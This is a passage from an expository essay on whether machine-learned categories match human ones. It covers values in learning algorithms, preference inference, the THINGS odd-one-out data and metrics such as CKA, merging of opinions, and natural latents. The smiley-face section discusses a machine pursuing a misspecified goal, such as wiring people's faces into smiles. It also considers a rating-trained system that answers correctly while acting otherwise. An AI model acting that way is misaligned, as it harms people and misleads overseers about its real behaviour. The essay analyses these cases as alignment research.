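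Sterkenburg thinks Johnson reaches the conclusion too quickly, and he divides a learning algorithm into two parts. The first is a general rule, such as updating by Bayes' rule or choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the examples. Theorists have defended these rules with arguments about rationality and accuracy that don't depend on the society or setting in which the rules are used. The second part is the bias for a particular subject. For example, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and gave it pattern detectors that worked at every position in the image. They relied on the factual claim that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others.

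Sterkenburg does not conclude that algorithms are free of values. LeCun's group wanted few misclassifications, but their training method needed a score that changes smoothly with the network's weights, and a count of mistakes doesn't, so they minimised the average squared error instead. They also had to pick a range for the random starting weights. Evidence about digits didn't determine either choice, and convenience played a part in both. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the ethical and social values that concern Johnson. I think it belongs with practical interests, and that treating it as a moral value would make it harder to notice the choices that are moral.

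Johnson also uses an argument from inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts a conclusion. She would tolerate more mistakes from a program that detects people to switch on an office light than from one that steers a car. Sterkenburg sets this argument aside but notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument for values in science.

It applies to categories directly. Suppose that two machines share a concept so exactly that both give an unfamiliar object a probability of 0.7 of being a cup. One tags photographs, and wrongly tagging an object as a cup is as bad as missing a cup. The other pours boiling water into whatever it classifies as a cup, and a spill is nine times as bad as leaving a cup empty. A machine that minimises expected cost should say "cup" when

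probability of cup > cost of a false "cup" / (cost of a false "cup" + cost of a missed cup)

The threshold is 1/2 for the tagger and 9/10 for the pourer, so the tagger labels the object a cup and the pourer doesn't, even though their evidence, weights and prior are the same. Values have changed how the machines sort things without changing the probability either assigns to the object being a cup.

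Most specialists side with Johnson on the broader question. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus among philosophers who work on science and values that value-free science is untenable, though one that is "far from complete". Sikorski and Liu are among those who disagree. They cite the Robot Scientist, a 2004 system that automatically proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and interpreted the results, and argue that only epistemic values were involved in how it built and tested hypotheses. An opponent could object that someone had to decide how much evidence was enough for the robot to discard a hypothesis, and that this threshold also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

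A more modest claim covers what the theorems establish. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning can't be free of theory, because it needs conceptual or theoretical resources to make any inference. A learner could have those resources, and share Haüy's principle with us, yet disagree with us on every political question.

### Smiling faces

The boundaries of some categories depend much more on what people care about. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and could not be fooled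 so easily.

Yudkowsky's reply describes the same problem as the cup example, but with higher stakes. A machine is trained on pictures of smiles labelled as positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled as negative. It is later shown a molecular smiley face. One rule that fits all the training labels classifies the face as positive, and another classifies it as negative.

He also counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either on or off, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A concept such as "smile" can include or exclude each image separately, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image.

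This repeats the no-free-lunch count on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky's distinctive claim is that the correct answer depends on what people want. He argues that Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks, with a different purpose, might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on people's complicated values in this way.

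New technology can also create cases that nobody has decided. Terri Schiavo was an American patient with severe brain damage, and people disagreed bitterly about whether ending her life support would be murder. Yudkowsky argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine the answer. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

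Trained networks have since handled such words much better than the essay suggested they would. A current language model answers no when asked whether covering the galaxy in molecular smiley faces would make people happy. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks trained on records of games now play chess, and Stockfish, a leading chess program, relies on a network trained on board positions. Critics say he counted possible concepts when he should have asked which ones networks tend to learn.

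Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a correct answer in conversation is weak evidence, because a system trained to produce answers that people rate highly would say the right thing about smiley faces regardless of what it would do if it controlled a factory. The critics answer that the system could not predict the ratings without having learned where people draw the line, and that Yudkowsky had said the real problem was communicating such lines. The critics are right about that, at least for cases that people can describe and already agree about. But the language model learned from a huge amount of human writing, including discussions of what people want, whereas Hibbard's machine was to learn from faces, voices and gestures. The model's success shows how much bias a network can pick up from language, but not that a network without that source would draw the line in the same place.

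Testing a concept on ordinary examples may also miss the failures that worried Yudkowsky. Suppose a network's concept of a smile is badly wrong about one possible object in a million, and the network gives those objects its highest scores. A test on a thousand objects chosen at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a machine that searched for the highest-scoring object would select one of the errors.

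To make their case, the critics need to show that networks agree with people on objects that a search selected for their high scores, and on cases that people settle only after an argument that was not in the training data. Yudkowsky's side needs more than a count to make its case, including examples of networks that still draw such boundaries in the wrong place despite plenty of human data, and evidence that more data or a better network doesn't fix these errors.

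Hibbard's plan would have failed even if the machine's concept of a human smile had matched ours exactly, because the plan gave the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky points out that a powerful machine with our concept could satisfy that goal by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

A machine might get around the difficulty by watching people and working out what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, two AI researchers, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about how rational people are. (This Armstrong is not the philosopher with the theory of properties.)

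They treat behaviour as the product of two things, a reward function that says how much the person wants each outcome and a planner that turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose that Ana drinks her tea as soon as she has poured it, and burns her tongue, every morning. At least four explanations fit:

| How Ana chooses | How much she wants to wait | How much she wants to drink at once |
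|---|---|---|
| sensibly, except when she is impatient | 1 | 0 |
| always the option she wants most | 0 | 1 |
| always the option she wants least | 1 | 0 |
| by habit, whatever she wants | 0 | 0 |

All four explanations predict that she will burn her tongue tomorrow, so observing her for another year of mornings would not help us choose between them. Her wants in the second explanation are the exact opposite of her wants in the third.

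Simplicity doesn't favour the sensible answer here, as one could hope it would with grue. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to predict what Ana does. Each of the last three explanations can be built from a description of her behaviour plus a few words, such as "and that is what she wants". The ordinary explanation therefore can't be much shorter than they are, and it may well be longer, because it has to describe both her wants and the particular ways she fails to act on them.

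Even if Ana told us that she hates burning her tongue, that alone wouldn't show what she wants, because talking is behaviour too. A perfectly rational Ana might want to burn her tongue and then complain about it. We reject that explanation only because we assume that people usually mean what they say.

A better reply is that people regularly work out what others want and mostly agree, often with the person concerned. This is true, and it is compatible with the theorem. People succeed because they bring similar assumptions to the task, presumably because they share an evolutionary history. A machine would need assumptions that lead to similar conclusions, but it need not inherit them. A network could learn them from novels, letters and advice columns, where people often explain what somebody wanted and why they did something else. The assumptions don't have to be identical to ours either.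 An observer who trusts what people say and one who watches for flinching would both conclude that Ana doesn't enjoy the burn.

These assumptions are closer to value judgements than a preference for short rules is. Calling the early sip a mistake means saying that Ana would have chosen better by waiting, which requires a standard for choosing well.

### "Cup" and "harm"

Neither the theorems nor ordinary usage supports treating "cup" as a matter of fact and "harm" as a matter of value. The theorems treat both words as ways of labelling items and require the same kind of bias for each. In ordinary usage, even "cup" involves somebody's purposes, because "made for drinking from" refers to what a maker wanted, and the town council had to consult its own aims before it could decide about paper cones. People can also see that a broken leg is a harm without having a moral theory.

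The difference is one of degree, but it is large. A machine could learn nearly all of "cup" by watching what people drink from, and one more labelled example usually settles a doubtful case. "Harm" depends far more on what people want, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. A tattoo and an assault can leave the same mark on the skin and differ in whether the person agreed to it. Some cases also require a decision about whose wants should count, or whether a patient's earlier wishes outweigh later ones. In a case like Schiavo's, there may be no agreed label for a machine to learn while people are still arguing, and perhaps none afterwards.

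## How is agreement between human and machine categories measured?

Researchers have to measure how well people agree with one another before they can judge how well a network agrees with people. When people see three photographs and are asked which object is the odd one out, only about two-thirds give the most common answer. A network that disagrees with some of them may therefore differ from them no more than they differ from one another.

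### The odd one out

The largest collection of such answers uses THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs showing 1,854 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and spaghetti. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Each person saw three photographs in a web browser and clicked on the object that seemed least like the other two. The researchers told people to focus on the object but didn't specify what should make it odd.

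The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200 of them, and an average pair of objects appeared together in only about eight trials. To fill the gaps, Hebart and colleagues looked for a short description of each object that would predict people's choices. Their program started by giving every object random scores on 90 dimensions. It predicted that people would keep together the two objects whose scores matched best, then adjusted the scores to improve its predictions. No score could be negative, and a penalty pushed unnecessary ones towards zero. The researchers ran the program 72 times from different starting points and kept the most reproducible result, which had 66 dimensions. One researcher looked at the objects that scored highest on each dimension and gave it a label, such as "colorful" or "animal-related".

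The 66 dimensions are a model of people's answers, and their number depends partly on the amount of data. An earlier set of 1.46 million answers produced 49 dimensions. With more data, for example, a narrower dimension for desserts replaced one for food.

The third object in a triplet acts as a context. People may keep a mug and a paper cone together when the third object is a wolf, but not when it is a milk jug. Hebart and colleagues define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. This gives one number per pair but averages away the kind of context effect Tversky found with Austria and its neighbours. A random third object is also usually unrelated to the other two, so the data separate cups from wolves better than they separate cups from jugs.

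Researchers can give a network the same test. They feed it the photographs and take its representation of each from one of its last layers. For each pair in a triplet, they measure similarity with the dot product, multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products. The object outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* defines a network's odd-one-out accuracy as the fraction of triplets on which it makes the same choice as a person. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, collected 20 million choices from a single network this way.

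Suppose a network has three units, which respond to handles, ceramic and signs of drinking. The mug activates all three (1, 1, 1), the paper cone only the last (0, 0, 1), and the milk jug the first two (1, 1, 0). The dot products are 2 for mug and jug, 1 for mug and cone, and 0 for cone and jug. The mug and jug are the most similar pair, so the network's odd one out is the cone.

A formula can turn the same similarities into probabilities, which is useful because people don't always give the same answer:

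P(cone is odd) = e^(S(mug, jug)/T) / [e^(S(mug, jug)/T) + e^(S(mug, cone)/T) + e^(S(cone, jug)/T)]

S is the similarity of a pair, and the temperature T sets how random the choices are. With T = 1, the network picks the cone 67% of the time, the jug 24% and the mug 9%. With T = 10, the three answers are almost equally likely.

### How high can a score go?

Suppose 30 people judge the same triplet, and 20 of them pick the jug, 6 the cone and 4 the mug. A model that gives one answer per triplet can agree with at most 20 of the 30. Hebart and colleagues had many people judge the same 1,000 triplets and found that, on average, about 68% gave the most common answer. This is the noise ceiling, the highest expected score for a model that predicts people's choices without any information about them as individuals. The 66 dimensions predict 64% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing, so they achieve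 almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement over chance.

A network can score high against the ceiling without resembling any particular person. In the example, two people picked at random would agree only about half the time. A network that copied one person perfectly would on average score lower on this triplet than a network that always gave the majority's answer, even if nobody gave the majority's answer on every triplet.

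### Comparing two tables of differences

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis to compare brain activity with computer models, and it works equally well for comparing people with networks. For each system, the analysis starts with a table of how differently the system treats each pair of items. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that this table captures which distinctions the system emphasises and which it plays down. The analysis compares only the tables, so nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of the network, which *Representational geometry* describes as often difficult.

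Take two animals, a wolf and a sheep, and two tools, a hammer and a saw. The first step is to get a dissimilarity for every pair from each system. For people, this could be the proportion of trials in which they did not keep the pair together. For the network, it could be the distance between the two activity patterns. Each table has four rows and four columns, but the diagonal is all zeros and the two halves are mirror images, so only six numbers matter. The second step is to list these six in the same order for both systems, and the third is to rank them from most alike to least alike. Here are some invented numbers:

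| Pair | People | Network | People's rank | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer, saw | 0.10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| wolf, sheep | 0.25 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| wolf, saw | 0.80 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| wolf, hammer | 0.85 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| sheep, hammer | 0.90 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| sheep, saw | 0.95 | 13 | 6 | 5 |

The last step is to correlate the ranks. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

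ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Four of the six pairs differ by one rank and the other two match, so the sum of d² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings would give about 0.

This network's correlation of 0.89 is high because it gets most of the broad division between animals and tools right. Yet the item it places closest to the wolf is the saw, not the sheep, perhaps because the photographs of the wolf and the saw both show teeth. Mahner and colleagues make the general criticism that a single number gives the degree of alignment but not the properties responsible for it.

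### Which differences count?

Two other measures are common. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, measures how closely two systems' tables of dot products match, after subtracting each unit's average activity:

CKA(A, B) = Σ KᴬKᴮ / √(Σ (Kᴬ)² × Σ (Kᴮ)²)

Kᴬ and Kᴮ are the two tables, and each sum runs over all their entries. Identical tables give 1.

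Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two systems have in common:

overlap(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items and Nᴬ(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in system A. In the example with k = 1, people and the network agree on the nearest neighbour of the sheep, the hammer and the saw but not of the wolf, so the overlap is 3/4. (Random neighbours would already give 1/3 with so few items.)

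The three measures ignore different things:

| Change made to one system | Rank correlation of distances | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate the whole space | same | same | same |
| enlarge every distance by the same factor | same | same | same |
| stretch long distances more than short ones, keeping their order | same | can fall | same |
| rearrange distant items without changing anyone's nearest neighbours | can fall | can fall | same |
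| make one unit count for more | can fall | can fall | can fall |

The third row comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), who rank these measures by strictness in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that studies of the same networks have reached conflicting conclusions partly because they used measures of different strictness. Researchers may also switch measures after seeing their results. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) reports that early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment between models, and it uses neighbour overlap, a less strict measure, for its main results.

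CKA ignores rotations, which leave every distance unchanged but can change which categories a system learns. The size-and-brightness learner and the learner that used mixtures of the two differed only by a rotation, so their CKA would be 1 despite their different categories. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about representations includes a choice of which changes count as mere redescription. Someone who says that two systems match should therefore also say what they would have counted as a difference.

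The last row of the table is another case of predicate weighting. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA and representational similarity analysis are sensitive to duplicated features. If a network had five copies of the unit that detects handles, handles would count five times, even though the network couldn't distinguish anything new.

### Adjusting the network first

In the cup example, the network picked the cone as the odd one out. If a researcher doubles the activity of its drinking unit, the dot product for mug and cone rises from 1 to 4, while the one for mug and jug stays at 2, so the network now picks the jug. Its choice changes because the researcher gave drinking more weight, without the network learning anything new.

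Many studies make adjustments like this. They choose the weights that best reproduce one set of human answers, then test the adjusted network on objects that were not used for the fitting. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested 20 image networks on the THINGS triplets with different amounts of freedom:

| What the researcher may adjust | Average accuracy | Range across the 20 networks |
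|---|---|---|
| nothing | 43% | 37–54% |
| one weight for each unit | 49% | 40–56% |
| any linear mixture of the units | 55% | 51–60% |

For a network with 1,024 units, fitting can adjust 1,024 numbers in the second row and more than a million in the third. Fitting also narrows the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 percentage points to 9, so the networks look more like each other as well as more like people.

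Because the test objects are new, the improvement can't come from memorising answers, so the network must contain information about properties that matter to people. But the weights that extract this information come from millions of human judgements. A good fit therefore shows that human categories can be read out of the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. If used to sort crockery, the original network would still separate the cone from the mug. The experimenter has supplied a shared bias after training and then measured the agreement it produced.

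In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between whether a researcher can translate one system's representations into another's and whether the two systems' individual concepts match one to one. In their experiments, training for good translation did not reliably make the concepts match.

A comparison is meaningless if it allows too much freedom in matching one representation to another. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every reversible linear mixture of units can't distinguish between any two networks with at least as many units as there are items, provided that the items' activity patterns are linearly independent. Some of the networks that Avitan and Golan tested have more units than THINGS has objects, so it is essential to test on objects not used in the fitting.

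Still, there are good reasons to allow some fitting. People weight dimensions differently in different contexts, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites work by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showing that distances in a space can predict human judgements very well once each dimension has a weight suited to the context. A network might also have all the right dimensions but weight them differently from people. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, and warn that a correlation between whole tables can then make two systems look less alike than they are.

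Researchers asked several AI models to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. They turned each model's 64,620 ratings into a map with eight dimensions, then rotated and stretched it to align with a map made from human ratings. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the match was close for lightness (a correlation of 0.93) and poor for red versus green (0.32). When they gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions before aligning it, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80. The ratings therefore contained information about hue that the eight-dimensional map did not capture.

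Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the maps could predict categories. They used a standard psychological model in which a person is more likely to put a rock in a category the more similar it is to the category's known members. The simplest version has three adjustable numbers, none of which changes the weight of a dimension. It predicted how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten types more accurately when it used GPT-4o's eight-dimensional map than when it used the human one. The human map may have been at a disadvantage, since only one or two people had rated most of the pairs. Still, GPT-4o's result is stronger evidence than a high score after a million adjustments, because fitted weights can't explain it.

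### Does the best fit identify the right network?

Researchers often compare many networks and treat the one that predicts people best as the best model of human vision. Avitan and Golan tested this inference by creating a situation where they knew the right answer.

Researchers first fitted each of the 20 networks to about 4.5 million human judgements, allowing any linear mixture of its units. They also set each network's temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's do, with a noise ceiling of 67.8%. They then used one network in place of the human participants to generate answers to new triplets. Starting again from the original units, they fitted all 20 networks to these answers, including the network that had generated them. If the method works, that network should predict the answers best.

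The researchers repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network to produce the answers 30 times. Guessing would find the right network 5% of the time. The method found it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments. Even with 4.2 million triplets, its success rate stayed below 80%.

A version of OpenAI's CLIP, a network that learns from images paired with text, was often wrongly picked as the source of answers that another network had produced. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The networks whose similarity structure had changed most when they were fitted to human data were especially hard to identify, which suggests that the fitting had erased much of what made them distinctive.

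Nearly 80% is far better than guessing, and confusing two very similar networks might not matter much, but the method also confused broad types of network. In a larger set of 30 networks, the winner had the same kind of training objective as the true source only about 73% of the time, and the same kind of architecture about 70% of the time. Researchers study these differences to learn which biases make a network's categories human-like. If networks trained on captions win a fitted comparison, captions may have made them more human-like, or those networks may just be easier to adjust.

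Less fitting made the right network easier to identify but lowered every network's accuracy. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree, instead of collecting more random triplets. They also note that real experiments are harder than their simulation, because none of the candidates is a human brain. The method can't reliably identify the right network even when that network is among the candidates, so its results in real experiments deserve less trust.

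### Whose categories are the target?

The noise ceiling treats all disagreement among people as noise, but much of it reflects consistent differences between them. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same triplet twice to one person, the two answers matched 86% of the time. By comparison, 68% of people gave the most common answer to a triplet. The 86% is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, the gap suggests that people have their own stable ways of judging similarity, so a model fitted to one person could score above the usual ceiling.

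Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, studied what these personal differences consist of, using ten datasets with about 20,000 people. People might all use the same dimensions in the same direction and differ only in the weights they give them, or some might reverse a dimension, preferring abstract paintings where most prefer figurative ones. Different weights were enough to explain the differences in judgements of faces. In one odd-one-out task with faces, a model based only on the average person predicted 59% of choices, and adding 20 answers from the individual raised this to 65%. Ratings of artworks also involved reversals, with 28% of people on the opposite side from the majority. That share was much smaller when another group rated the same works, so it depended on who took part.

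Ratings of art measure taste, and a person who dislikes abstract paintings can still recognise one. The results for faces are more relevant to categories, and they suggest a limit on how much fitting is fair. If changing the weights of shared dimensions is enough to turn one person's judgements into another's, then a network that needs only the same kind of change differs from people no more than they differ from each other, but this does not hold for a network whose dimensions must be mixed using a million numbers. Avitan and Golan likewise suggest using the variation between people to constrain the fitting.

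Agreement also depends on the objects. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* describes a similarity task with wood samples. All four responses to a triplet matched 47% of the time, and three of the four matched another 36% of the time. If people had chosen at random between the two possible answers, all four would have matched only 12.5% of the time.

Measured agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used 190 of the THINGS objects and collected separate judgements of how they look, what kind of thing they are and which settings they belong to. A dog and a lead, for example, go together only in the settings they belong to. The original THINGS instructions left people to choose which kind of similarity to judge, so a network's answer could differ from the human one and still be correct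 for another kind of similarity.

Culture is the least measured part of this variation. *Aligned Machine* (2026) cites research showing that culture shapes human judgements, and notes that researchers often treat disagreement as a sign that several readings are reasonable. The THINGS data are a poor basis for estimating the size of these differences. Hebart and colleagues warn that the list of objects represents American English, which may bias the results, and they recruited everyone through one online marketplace for paid tasks. A speaker of a language that divides cups, glasses and bowls differently might sort the same photographs differently, and a network that agreed with that speaker would get a lower score for it.

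## Can a shared world make different learners agree?

Learners that start with different biases may end up agreeing if they keep observing the same things. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that Bayesian learners must do so, provided they agree from the start about what is possible. Their theorem seriously challenges step 4 of the argument for alien categories, which infers different categories from different biases.

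Suppose that either 20% or 80% of the cups a factory makes leak. One inspector starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 20%, and another with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 80%. They test ten cups together and find two leaks. A leak is four times as likely if the rate is 80%, and a sound cup is four times as likely if the rate is 20%. Eight sound cups and two leaks therefore multiply each inspector's odds in favour of 20% by 4⁶, or 4,096.

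| | Chance that the next cup leaks, before testing | Odds in favour of 20% after ten cups | Chance that the next cup leaks, after ten cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector | 20.6% | 405,504 to 1 | 20.0% |
| Second inspector | 79.4% | about 41 to 1 | 21.4% |

A third inspector who gave the 20% rate zero probability at the start would still expect 80% of cups to leak, even after testing a million.

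Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, state the theorem for endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners assign, and suppose that Q rules out everything that P rules out. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the following happens as data accumulate:

largest |P(E | data so far) − Q(E | data so far)| over all future events E → 0

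The events can concern the whole future, such as "fewer than a quarter of all cups made from now on will leak". Q can also be the process that generates the data, in which case P's predictions become accurate.

Two learners can agree that every finite run is possible and still fail the condition. If one inspector is certain that the leak rate is exactly 20% and another is certain that it is exactly 21%, both think that any run of a thousand cups is possible. But the first is sure that the long-run share of leaks will be 20%, which the second considers impossible, and they never come to agree. Inspectors who each spread some probability over every rate from 0 to 100% do meet the condition, however differently they spread it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that, for an unknown quantity like the leak rate, the learners need only agree about which events have probability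 zero.

Pomatto and colleagues also prove that this agreement is essentially necessary. It is therefore a shared bias, though a much weaker one than sharing our weights, and two arbitrary learners would not have it. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* proves that two learners with randomly drawn priors, on a very broad definition of "random", have no chance of coming to agree even about the next observation. Real learners are not random draws, as discussed under the no-free-lunch theorems, so this result doesn't predict that people and machines will disagree. It does show that data alone won't bring every pair of learners to agree.

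The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. An inspector who started with odds of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against the 20% rate would need to test about 1,700 cups to reach even odds, and for any number of cups, there is a prior strong enough that testing them all would not be enough. The learners must also watch the same stream of data indefinitely, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* puts it. The photographs of mugs never included a paper cone, so two learners could agree about every future photograph from that collection and never agree about cones.

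### Same predictions, different concepts

Learners who agree about everything they will observe can still explain it differently. Suppose that the inspectors can't test the cups and see only that 30% of them carry a red sticker. One believes that the stickers mark the leaking cups, so 30% leak. The other believes that 20% leak, and that all of those and one in eight of the sound cups, by mistake, get stickers (0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3). Both expect the same rate of stickers, so seeing more cups will never bring them to agree about how many leak.

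Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this problem to Quine, who argued that theories with the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. They also point out that people seem to overcome it. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that babies and their parents have similar concepts, but weak evidence that the world is the reason, because babies and parents also have the same kind of brain.

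### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who does research on AI alignment, thinks that the world is mostly responsible. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

- The world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it.
- These small summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
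- A wide variety of other learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

A kettle of water contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the kitchen who wants to know whether it will burn them needs only the temperature. The first claim is that most of the world can be summarized in this way. The second, that people's everyday concepts match the best summaries, could be false even if the first were true, because those concepts might be cruder or depend on human purposes. The third, that different learners will arrive at the same summaries, could fail even if the first two held, because a learner might have no use for a summary or no means of finding it.

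David Lewis offered no mechanism that would lead a learner to his natural properties. Wentworth's hypothesis includes one, since a learner with limited memory does better by storing the temperature than by storing a list of molecules.

### When one learner's concept can be translated into another's

Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about latent variables that bears on the third claim. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two learners, Alice and Bob, divide the world into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them. Each has a latent variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two parts. Alice wants to be sure that Bob could work out the value of her variable from his, whichever such variable he uses.

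She can be sure of this exactly when her variable Λ is what they call a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose a potter glazes each batch of mugs either red or blue, with equal probability, and puts one mug from the batch in each of two boxes. An assistant rolls a die for each mug and paints the result on its base. The batch colour is a natural latent because either mug reveals it and, once you know it, the number on one mug doesn't help you guess anything about the other.

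Suppose Alice's variable is the colour, and Bob's is the colour together with the number on the first mug. Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, so it is a legitimate way to explain the boxes. He translates it into Alice's by dropping the number.

The same argument works for any other variable Bob might have used. Suppose one of its values did not determine the colour, so that either mug could be red or blue. By mediation, the two mugs are independent given that value, so the first could be red while the second is blue. But the mugs always match, so every value of Bob's variable must determine the colour.

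Alice cannot have this guarantee without the redundancy condition, which requires her variable to be recoverable from each mug alone. Bob could use either mug as his variable, since each accounts for everything the mugs have in common, and Alice's variable must be recoverable from whichever he uses. If she had included the number on the first mug, Bob could not have reconstructed her variable from the colour alone.

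The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. Unless the coin is very close to fair, both batches give the same answer. After seeing the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's answer is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. This 0.058 bits is the redundancy error. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore work out Carol's answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remaining, twice the redundancy error.

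The guarantee soon becomes worthless as noise increases. Suppose the potter packs a mug of the wrong colour in the second box one time in ten, and Alice uses the colour of the first mug. Seeing the second mug then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first mug's colour. The theorem guarantees only that Bob's uncertainty about that colour will be at most 0.94 bits, and he would have 1 bit of uncertainty if he knew nothing.

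Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many situations contain no natural latent. They expect to find one when distant regions of a gas share a temperature, when two long series of rolls come from the same biased die, and when one part of a system hardly changes while the rest is thoroughly mixed. "Cup" is a harder case. If X₁ is how an object looks and X₂ is what people do with it, neither is enough to tell whether the object is a cup, because some vases look like cups and some people drink from jam jars.

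Two learners may also disagree even if their concepts can be translated into each other. Two natural latents for the same parts of the world must determine each other, but they can arrange their values differently. For example, one learner might record temperature in degrees and another might use an arbitrary code for each degree. Anyone with the code book could translate perfectly between them, but the first learner would treat 20° and 21° as similar and the second might not, and they could draw the line around "hot" in different places.

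Two of the theorem's assumptions already require agreement. The learners must make the same predictions, which Blackwell and Dubins guarantee only in the limit, and they must divide their observations into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive but unproven reasons to expect learners to use natural latents at all. A natural latent is the smallest variable that connects the parts, which suits a learner with little capacity. It can also be inferred from any part, which helps a learner whose inputs are unreliable.

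### Do the learners have to be alike?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post, argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because they resemble each other. It gives examples of how they might differ. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". A tarantula would not acquire a good concept of Bulgaria even if Bulgarians elected it president. Someone who has lived only on North Sentinel Island has no concept of a laptop.

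The most precise example is a game on a board of 36 black or white pixels. A program moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. One program could contain a separate instruction for each pixel in each colour, 72 in all. If training penalised long programs, the result might have only four instructions, which would use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the game instead rewarded white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, a short program would use "rim" and "middle" and would not need "top half", even though the board, the sensor and the pressure to be short are the same.

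The author concludes that if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

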